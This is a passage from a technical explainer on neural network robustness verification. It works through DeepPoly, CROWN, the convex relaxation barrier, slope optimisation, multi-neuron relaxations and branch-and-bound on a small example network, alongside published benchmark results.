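3. x11 ≤ (x5 + x6) + 0.5·(x5 − x6) + 2 = 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2
4. x11 ≤ 1.5·(0.5·x3 + 1) + 0.5·(0.5·x4 + 1) + 2 = 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4
5. x11 ≤ 0.75·(x1 + x2) + 0.25·(x1 − x2) + 4 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4
6. x11 ≤ 5.5.

Stopping at step 2 and inserting the limits x7 ≤ 3 and x8 ≤ 2 would have given a bound of 6. Continuing to step 3 tightens the bound because x6 raises x7 but lowers x8, and these effects partly cancel.

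The full result for the example network is:

| Neuron | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −2 to 2 |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | −2 to 2 |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | 0 to 3 |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | −2 to 2 |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | 0 to 3 |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 1 to 5.5 |
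| x12 | x10 | x10 | 0 to 2 |

Carrying the zonotope calculation through to x11 as well allows a comparison of all three methods:

| Method | Range of x7 | Range of x11 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ's rule) | −1 to 3 | −0.25 to 5.5 |
| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | 1 to 5.5 |
| True range | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |

DeepPoly still cannot answer Query B, which asks whether x7 is always at most 2.5. Query A needs one more step because the ranges of x11 and x12 overlap.

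DeepPoly visits each neuron once, in order, but for every affine neuron it substitutes bounds backwards through the layers to the inputs, which takes up most of the running time. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons, one such substitution takes time proportional to n²·L, so the whole analysis takes time proportional to about n³·L², far less than the exponential worst case of an exact verifier. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel. A user can also save time by stopping the substitution early and using the stored numeric bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that always stopping after a single layer reduces the method to interval arithmetic.

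### Why there is only one lower bound

It might seem wasteful to discard one side of the triangle when both lower bounds are valid. The trouble starts when several ReLUs feed into one neuron. If x5 and x6 each had two lower bounds, back-substitution would produce four for x7:

0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4.

If each unstable ReLU kept two lower bounds, a sum with positive coefficients on p of them would have up to 2^p lower bounds. A neuron with positive weights from 100 unstable ReLUs could have about 10^30, and the number would grow with every layer. With one lower bound per neuron, each substitution replaces one linear expression with another.

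When DeepPoly chooses y ≥ z, it records l, the lower limit of z, as the numeric lower limit of y. For example, if z lies between −1 and 3, DeepPoly records −1. It does this even though 0 would also be a valid limit, since the output of a ReLU is never negative.

The recorded lower limit is −1 rather than 0 because Singh and colleagues require every point allowed by the linear bounds to lie within the numeric ranges too. The bound y ≥ z allows y to be −1 when z is −1. The real network never produces that point, but the abstraction contains it, so later steps have to treat it correctly. If the recorded limit were 0 and another ReLU followed directly, DeepPoly would classify that ReLU as active and copy its input to its output, giving −1 for y = −1 when the correct output is 0. The transformers' soundness proofs rely on this rule because each transformer uses only the numeric range to determine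 which case applies.

### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which is nearly the same method as DeepPoly but is not described in terms of abstract domains. CROWN derives two explicit linear functions of the input for each output of the network, one that bounds the output from below and one that bounds it from above. Like DeepPoly, it works backwards through the layers and replaces each activation function with an upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient.

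An explicit formula makes it easy to handle input regions other than boxes. Over a ball of radius ε around x0, the largest value of a linear function a·x + c is

a·x0 + c + ε·‖a‖,

where the norm ‖a‖ depends on how the ball measures distance. For the L-infinity distance, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The bound x11 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 then gives 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, as before. For the Euclidean distance it is the ordinary length of a, so over a disc of radius 1 the same bound gives about 5.12.

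Salman and colleagues state that CROWN and DeepPoly give numerically identical bounds, while *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, describes their rules for the lower line as slightly different. The published rules differ only when u = −l, where CROWN uses y ≥ z and DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0. This equality is unlikely with trained weights, but it occurs in the example network. There, CROWN's rule gives x7 a range of −2 to 3 and x8 a range of −3 to 3, and it raises the upper limit of x11 from 5.5 to 6. Keeping the tighter of the CROWN and interval limits for each neuron would bring it back to 5.5.

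CROWN can use quadratic bounds as well as linear ones, while DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its endpoints outwards.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far an image could change before CROWN could no longer guarantee its label. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose lower line is always parallel to the chord, as in DeepZ. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the average guaranteed L-infinity distance was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, an increase of 26%. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core.

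Backward bounding of this kind is still in use in 2026. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it is similar to the backward pass that computes gradients during training and takes about as long. The tool described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) first uses interval arithmetic to find the ReLUs that are certainly stable, then runs CROWN's backward pass from an intermediate layer only if that layer feeds unstable ones. Other tools adjust the slope of the lower line, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats DeepPoly as the special case with no adjustment.

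### The 2019 results

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on local robustness, using the first 100 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. They left out images that the network misclassified. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units. ε was the largest change allowed to any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the smallest MNIST network, they compared four tools on a single processor thread. DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same properties as each other, while AI2 proved far fewer and was much slower. The remaining tests compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ. The table gives a selection.

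| Network | Hidden units | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
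| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly's advantage was largest on the fully connected networks, especially those with sigmoid or tanh. It was also faster there, by up to seven times on CIFAR-10. It did better on ReLU networks partly because tighter ranges leave fewer neurons unstable, so fewer ReLUs need an approximation.

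The convolutional networks in the table had all been trained with DiffAI, a method that uses set abstractions during training to make networks more robust. On these networks, DeepPoly did better than DeepZ only at the larger values of ε, and it was slower. On the network with 88,500 units, it took an average of 400 seconds per image, compared with 133 for DeepZ. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the layer before, and DeepZ's data structures take better advantage of this.

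Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise than the other tools, but their figures include ties and a few cases where DeepZ was slightly more precise. With at most 100 images per test, a gap of one percentage point is about one image. There is no reason to expect DeepPoly to be more precise every time. Its area for an unstable ReLU is never larger than DeepZ's, but the rule is applied to each neuron separately, and the smallest area at every neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound at the output. In the example network, two lower lines with equal areas led to different limits for x11.

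The ETH Zurich group later combined DeepZ and DeepPoly in one tool, the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*. ERAN lets users switch off the area rule. It also includes a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors and can handle much larger networks.

### Proving robustness to rotation

Rotating an image is harder to analyse than changing its brightness, because the rotated images do not form a box. Each pixel in a rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, and all the pixels change together as the angle changes. Finding a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over all the angles gives a box that contains every rotated image, but it also contains many images that are not rotations of the original.

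Singh and colleagues dealt with this by dividing up the angles. They took one MNIST image of a 3, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation from −45 to 65 degrees. They tried four ways of enclosing the resulting images in boxes:

| Boxes passed to DeepPoly | Pieces used to compute each box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not proved |
| 1 | 10,000 | not proved |
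| 220 | 1 | not proved |
| 220 | 300 | proved |

In the successful attempt, each of the 220 boxes covered half a degree. Each half-degree was split into 300 pieces. Interval arithmetic gave the pixel limits for each piece, and the box was the smallest one containing all 300 results. DeepPoly then proved that the network, which had 610 hidden units, gave the right label throughout every box. The whole proof took about eight minutes.

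The DeepPoly paper describes this as the first proof of robustness to rotations with this kind of averaging, although the proof covers only one image and a small network. The paper also notes that repeatedly dividing the input region in this way could make DeepPoly a complete verifier.

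## Why can bounds fail to prove a property that is true?

DeepPoly could not prove Query B because its upper bound for x7 is 3, and the property allows at most 2.5. The true maximum is 2. Restoring the side of the triangle that DeepPoly drops around each unstable ReLU does not change the result.

### The triangle relaxation

The *triangle relaxation* keeps all three sides: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the chord. It is the tightest convex relaxation that involves only a ReLU's input z and output y. Back-substitution cannot handle two lower bounds per neuron efficiently, but a linear programming solver can handle the inequalities for the whole network at once.

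For Query B, the linear program maximises x5 + x6 over the input square, with a triangle for each of the two ReLUs. The maximum cannot exceed DeepPoly's limit of 3, because the two chords that DeepPoly added to get that limit are still among the constraints. The solver can reach 3 at the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where x3 and x4 are both 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. In the real network, both outputs would be 1.

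Better slopes for the lower lines would not help either, because an upper limit on x5 + x6 uses only the chords. The ranges for x3 and x4 cannot be tightened, since −2 to 2 is already exact. The chord lies above the ReLU by 1 − |z|/2, so it is exact only when z is −2 or 2. Since |x3| + |x4| is at most 2 everywhere in the input square, x3 and x4 can never both be at an end of their ranges, and the two chords together overestimate x7 by at least 1 at every input.

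### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved a limit on methods that take a range for each neuron's input and then relax each activation function separately over that range. None of these methods can give tighter bounds than the tightest relaxation of this kind, which for ReLU networks is the triangle. Salman and colleagues called this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. It applies to DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, and to several methods that solve a *dual* problem, a companion optimisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound.

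The barrier would matter little in practice if the best possible bounds were nearly exact and existing methods were far from reaching them. To check this, Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds directly. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

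They compared the results with a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter, a gradient-based attack, and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit. The table shows some results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The percentages are estimates of the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some allowed change. The attack gives a lower bound on this error, and the two relaxations give upper bounds.

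| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To tighten the bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| To tighten the bounds | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

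In the first row, the best linear program gives a bound about nine percentage points lower than the fast method's, but still at least 13 points above the true error. The exact solver's column contains ranges where the solver ran out of time on some images.

A second experiment measured the largest change that the methods could prove safe, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, that change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which the attack succeeded. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked.

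Some convex relaxations are not subject to the barrier. Salman and colleagues list several methods outside their framework, including semidefinite relaxations, which can represent interactions between neurons in a layer, and relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the affine step before it. The barrier also does not apply to exact search or splitting into cases.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops the idea of including the affine step. Its relaxation still handles one ReLU at a time, but the inequalities can use each input to the weighted sum separately. Since x1 is at most 1, x5 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and x6 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these gives x7 ≤ 2, which proves Query B. The triangle cannot give this bound because it relates x5 only to the sum x3. In tests on networks from the ERAN collection, a fast propagation method based on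 such inequalities did better than the strongest method subject to the barrier.

### Optimising the slopes

A cheaper way to improve the bounds is to choose the lower lines more carefully. DeepPoly's area rule takes no account of how the neuron affects the output, and any line y ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 would also be valid. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced the method now known as alpha-CROWN, which treats these slopes as adjustable parameters:

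1. Choose starting slopes with a quick rule and compute the output bound by back-substitution.
2. Compute how the bound would change with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks.
3. Move every slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and return any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

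Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. It also runs well on graphics processors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say it can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes only match the bound from the triangle linear program. But alpha-CROWN can also recompute those ranges as the slopes change, which an ordinary linear program cannot do because the problem would no longer be linear.

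The example network shows the effect. With the same slope α for both ReLUs in the first layer, the upper limit of x8 comes from

x8 = x5 − x6 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) − α·x4 = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

CROWN's rule for ties sets the slope α to 1, which gives x8 an upper limit of 3. Any α from 0 to 0.5 lowers that limit to 2. The lower limit of x8 improves in the same way, from −3 to −2, so the chord for x10 drops from 0.5·x8 + 1.5 to 0.5·x8 + 1. This reduces the upper limit of x11 from 6 to 5.5. A linear program built with CROWN's original ranges would still return 6.

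Alpha-CROWN does not break the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues' linear programs had already made every hidden range as tight as the framework allows, so alpha-CROWN can improve only on linear programs that start from looser ranges. The choice of slopes affects Query A but not Query B.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) measured the error that remains by comparing each method's lower bound on the network's margin with the true minimum, found with an exact solver, for ten MNIST images. The margin is the score for the correct label minus the score for another label.

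| Largest change per pixel | Average error, CROWN | Average error, alpha-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.472 | 0.467 |
| 0.1 | 42.7 | 35.5 |

At the smaller radius, the slopes barely mattered and both errors were about 7% of the true minimum. At the larger radius, optimisation removed about a sixth of the error, but the remaining error was on average five times the size of the true minimum. Optimisation also raised the time per image from about 2 to 112 milliseconds. Larger regions usually contain more unstable neurons, which probably explains why optimisation helped more there.

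### Relaxing several neurons together

Query B fails under the triangle relaxation because the triangles ignore the relationship between x3 and x4. In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, proposed k-ReLU, which relaxes up to k unstable ReLUs in a layer together. For a pair of ReLUs it works as follows:

1. Use a method such as DeepPoly to bound the two inputs, their sum and their difference.
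2. Divide the resulting region into four parts, according to which of the ReLUs are active. Within each part, both outputs are linear functions of the inputs.
3. Compute the *convex hull* of the four parts, meaning the smallest convex shape that contains them all, in the four-dimensional space of the two inputs and two outputs.
4. Add the inequalities that describe this shape to the linear program for the network.

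In the example network, x3 + x4 = 2·x1 and x3 − x4 = 2·x2, so both lie between −2 and 2. This confines x3 and x4 to a diamond, |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2, where the triangle relaxation had assumed a square. The largest value of a linear expression over a convex hull occurs at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners of the four parts:

| x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x5 + x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
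| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So x7 is at most 2, which proves Query B. The new inequality from k-ReLU is 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2. It is the diamond constraint in another form, since 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues use the same first layer in their example, but their next neuron is x5 + 2·x6, and joint relaxation lowers its upper bound from 5 to 4.

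The improvement can grow from layer to layer in a deep network. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the volume of the box around the outputs fell from 4.5 × 10^14 with single neurons to 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so its sides were about eight times shorter on average with triples than with single neurons.

### The cost of joint constraints

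A group of k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of states, and computing a convex hull becomes much harder as dimensions are added. Computing the exact hull for a whole layer is therefore infeasible, and Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) report in *PRIMA* that even a single group of four ReLUs takes several minutes. Their method splits the calculation into lower-dimensional steps and computes a slightly larger shape in under 50 milliseconds. They found that many overlapping groups of three worked better than a few larger ones. PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh.

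One test used an ordinarily trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, the first 1,000 test images, and an ε of 0.026. DeepPoly proved robustness for about 16% of the images. The k-ReLU verifier proved it for 44%, taking about 310 seconds per image, and PRIMA for 51%, taking about 160 seconds. The true share could be as high as 84%. On a tanh network with nine layers, PRIMA raised the number of images proved robust from 18 to 52 out of 100, but the time per image rose from 0.4 to 183 seconds.

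Joint constraints may be worth computing for only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three unstable neurons from one layer. They adapt a rule that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split on, since it already identifies the neurons whose loose bounds weaken the result most. Two neurons need four combinations of signs in the joint constraints, three need 20, and four would need 72.

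They added this method to Marabou, which used it once at the start and then went back to DeepPoly. The tests covered 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks with various activation functions, and each query had a 235-minute time limit.

| Network | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly | Solved with a few joint neurons | Solved with nearly all neurons in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
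| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope, whereas ReLU sets them to zero. The partial method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on one network. It was slower than DeepPoly on many easy queries because they did not need the extra constraints. Relaxing nearly all the neurons usually took too long, but it solved every query on the bilinear network, where the partial method solved 29. Shmuel and Katz implemented this version themselves, so its low total does not show how a specialised tool such as PRIMA would have performed.

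### Limits of convex relaxations

Some limits apply whatever weights a network has. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network that a given method can bound exactly. For some convex piecewise linear functions of a single input, no such network exists for interval arithmetic. For DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, one exists for every convex piecewise linear function of a single input, and for multi-neuron relaxations, one exists for the non-convex functions too.

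With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the network

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

The chord gives an upper bound of 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which can reach 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. By the earlier expressivity result, the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any other ReLU network for this function either. The k-ReLU method does not help with this network, because it groups only unstable neurons and the network has just one. A relaxation that also tracks the stable neuron carrying x2 gives the correct maximum of 1.

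Mao and colleagues also proved that no fixed multi-neuron relaxation is exact for every network, even if it relaxes whole layers optimally. In one of their examples, the first part of a network maps the input square to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second part computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose minimum over this shape is 1. But the point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex shape that contains the spikes also contains that point. The second part outputs 0 there, so the computed lower bound cannot be above 0.

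Relaxing several layers together removes the error in this example, but adding layers that copy their inputs can separate the two parts again. Mao and colleagues show that this works against any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers less than one, and that scaling the output weights makes the error as large as desired. They call this the *universal convex barrier* and checked all their proofs in the Lean proof assistant. A complete verifier therefore needs something besides a fixed convex relaxation, such as splitting into cases.

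These theorems are about exact bounds for the hardest networks, but a proof needs only a bound on the right side of a threshold. For Query B, any upper bound of 2.5 or less is enough.

### Training networks to suit the bounds

Engineers can also tighten a network's bounds through *certified training*. This minimises an upper bound on the error over a whole region around each training example, whereas ordinary training minimises the error only on the examples themselves. Certified training therefore favours weights that make the network robust and the bound tight.

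The last two rows of Salman and colleagues' results come from networks they trained this way, using Wong and Kolter's dual method. At ε = 0.1, the best linear program was within 3 percentage points of the true robust error, while the gap for the network trained on attacked images was at least 27 points. Salman and colleagues therefore accept that the barrier need not stop people from building networks with strong guarantees. They point out that even interval arithmetic, which usually gives loose bounds, had produced state-of-the-art verified accuracy when researchers used it carefully in training.

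The main objection to certified training is that it reduces accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the certified network misclassified 4.1% of unmodified test images, compared with 2.1% for the network with ordinary training. At ε = 0.3 it misclassified 39.2%. Müller and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had trained with a similar method for changes of up to 8/255. The network classified 290 of the 1,000 test images correctly, and PRIMA proved robustness for 249 of those. They argue that networks with ordinary training are more relevant to real applications, as well as harder to verify. Certified training also doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network without changing it.

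Some of the lost accuracy may come from the relaxations used in training. Existing methods use single-neuron relaxations, which cannot exactly bound even the maximum of two inputs. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, because every continuous piecewise linear function can be expressed by some network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their proof constructs such a network by adding neurons that clip the output to its true range. This requires knowing the range in advance, so the proof does not provide a practical training method, which they leave to future work.

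## How do current verifiers combine bounds with case splitting?

Most complete verifiers now use *branch and bound*. They first bound the whole query with a fast incomplete method such as CROWN. If the bound is too weak, they split the query into cases and bound each one separately, which is easier because each case has fewer unstable ReLUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, works this way. For smaller networks, it can also pass the query to a mixed-integer solver, along with tight bounds from alpha-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues list most of the techniques below among the tool's components.

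### The algorithm

A typical verifier goes through five steps:

1. **Attack.** Run a gradient-based attack. If it finds a counterexample, answer "violated".
2. **Bound.** Compute bounds over the whole input region. If they prove the property, answer "proved".
3. **Choose a split.** Take an unsettled case (at first, the whole query) and pick an unstable ReLU. Create one case in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
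4. **Bound the children.** Discard each new case whose bound proves the property, and add the others to the list of unsettled cases.
5. **Stop.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty, which means "proved", or until time runs out, which means "unknown". If a case still fails when none of its ReLUs is unstable, it contains a counterexample.

The cases form a tree, and the ones at the ends of its branches are called leaves.

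On image classifiers, the attack finds most counterexamples, and splitting mainly helps prove true properties. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on four sets of image queries. The attack found all 307 reported violations before any splitting began.

### Query B as a tree

DeepPoly's upper bound for x7 was 3, but Query B needs a bound of 2.5. The table shows the bound after each split. "x3 active" means the ReLU with input x3 is active.

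| Case | Upper bound on x7 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1) = x1 + 2 | 3 |
| x3 inactive | 0 + (0.5·x4 + 1) | 2 |
| x3 active | x3 + (0.5·x4 + 1) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| x3 active, x4 active | x3 + x4 = 2·x1 | 2 |
| x3 active, x4 inactive | x3 = x1 + x2 | 2 |

Splitting on x3 proves the property in the inactive half. In the active half the bound is still 3, because at x1 = x2 = 1 the chord for x6 allows a value of 1 when the true value is 0. Splitting the active half on x4 removes that chord. The tree then has three leaves, each with a bound of 2, so the property holds. Checking every combination of the two ReLUs would have taken four cases.

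Each split replaces one relaxed ReLU with an exact linear function, so a leaf with no unstable ReLUs contains no relaxed ReLUs. This makes an incomplete bounding method complete because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split, as in Reluplex. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that a leaf is also settled if its constraints contradict each other, since it then cannot contain a counterexample.

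### Choosing a ReLU

Which ReLU the verifier splits on can make a large difference. Suppose it must check whether x11 is always at most 5.2, and DeepPoly's upper bound is 5.5. Splitting on x3 leaves the bound at 5.5 in the active half. Splitting on x8 lowers it to 5 in one half and 4 in the other, which proves the property.

Trying every possible split would take too long on a large network. A common rule called BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching uses such estimates to pick a few candidates, then computes the bounds each would give. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Beta-CROWN* that, on 100 queries for a CIFAR-10 network, filtered smart branching reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

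A split does not always tighten the computed bound, since alpha-CROWN may settle on different slopes in each case. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in alpha-beta-CROWN in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths through the tree on four of their five networks, and along 72% of the paths on the fifth.

Their tool uses this regularity to skip cases. It fixes several ReLUs at once, taking larger and larger steps down a path until the bound proves the property, then searches back for the shallowest case the bound can prove. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

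### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also cut the input box in half along one input. This narrows the ranges of many neurons at once, and it works for any activation function. For Query B, three boxes are enough:

| Range of x1 | DeepPoly's upper bound on x7 |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

Input splitting works best when the network has few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu aircraft network gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network would give 2^3072. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore treat ACAS Xu as a benchmark for input splitting and concentrate on image classifiers, where splitting on ReLUs works better.

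Input splitting can also fail to prove properties that hold with no margin. If the property in Query B were x7 ≤ 2, no finite number of input splits would prove it with DeepPoly's bounds. One box always contains the corner x1 = x2 = 1, however small the boxes are. The ReLU for x4 is unstable in that box, so its chord raises the bound slightly above 2. Splitting on ReLUs gives a bound of exactly 2.

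### How beta-CROWN uses a split

Replacing a ReLU with a linear function uses only part of the information in a split. The case "x3 active" also excludes every input where x1 + x2 is negative, but CROWN still computes bounds over the whole input square.

Ignoring the constraint x3 ≥ 0 after the split can make a bound worse than it was before. With x3 active, x7 = x3 + x6. Since x6 ≥ 0, x7 is at least x3 = x1 + x2, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square. The lower bound on x7 before the split was 0. A linear program would handle the constraint correctly, but solving one for every leaf is slow.

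Beta-CROWN adds the constraint to the linear bound with a non-negative multiplier β. For the case "x3 active", it subtracts β·x3 from the expression it wants to bound from below. Since x3 is never negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. Here the new expression is

x3 − β·x3 = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2),

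and its minimum over the whole square is −2·|1 − β|. Setting β to 1 restores the lower limit of 0.

In general, back-substitution gives a lower bound a·x + c on the output, plus a term β·(p·x + q) that comes from the split. If the inputs lie within ε of a centre x0 in the L-infinity distance, the bound for one split is

the maximum over β ≥ 0 of: a·x0 + c + β·(p·x0 + q) − ε·(sum of |a_j + β·p_j|).

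In the example, a is (1, 1), p is (−1, −1), and c, q and x0 are all zero. When a split makes a ReLU inactive, beta-CROWN adds β times the ReLU's input instead of subtracting it. Each split has its own multiplier. The verifier optimises the multipliers together with alpha-CROWN's slopes, and any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints.

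The multipliers also make the method complete. Plain CROWN can't recognise a leaf whose constraints contradict each other. For example, two ReLUs with inputs x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5 can never both be active. If both have the multiplier β, the added terms are

−β·(x − 0.5) − β·(−x − 0.5) = β.

The lower bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, which shows that the leaf is empty.

All the cases need the same sequence of matrix calculations with different numbers, so a graphics processor can handle many of them together. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the library behind alpha-beta-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. They found that memory was the main limit, and that the slopes stored for each neuron used more of it than the network's weights did.

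Wang and colleagues compare beta-CROWN with an older verifier that solves linear programs and uses the same BaBSR rule. On the CIFAR-10 queries, the older verifier handled about one case every 2.3 seconds and timed out on 36% of the queries. Beta-CROWN handled about 2,250 cases per second and timed out on 6%. The two verifiers ran on different hardware, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

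Splitting can also prove robustness for more images than a tighter relaxation can in a similar amount of time. On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA proved robustness for 51% of the images, while beta-CROWN took an average of 102 seconds and proved it for 69.9%. Some of this improvement came from a mixed-integer solver, which tightened the ranges of hidden neurons before the splitting began.

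### Cutting planes

Another way to reduce splitting is to tighten the relaxation for many cases at once. A mixed-integer program gives each unstable ReLU an indicator z, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. For the first ReLU of the example network, the constraints are

x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x3, x5 ≤ 2·z3 and x5 ≤ x3 + 2·(1 − z3).

If z3 can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints describe the triangle relaxation. The linear program for Query B reached x7 = 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where z3 and z4 are both 0.75. A *cutting plane*, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that excludes fractional solutions like this one but keeps every solution in which the indicators are 0 or 1. The k-ReLU inequality 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2 is one example.

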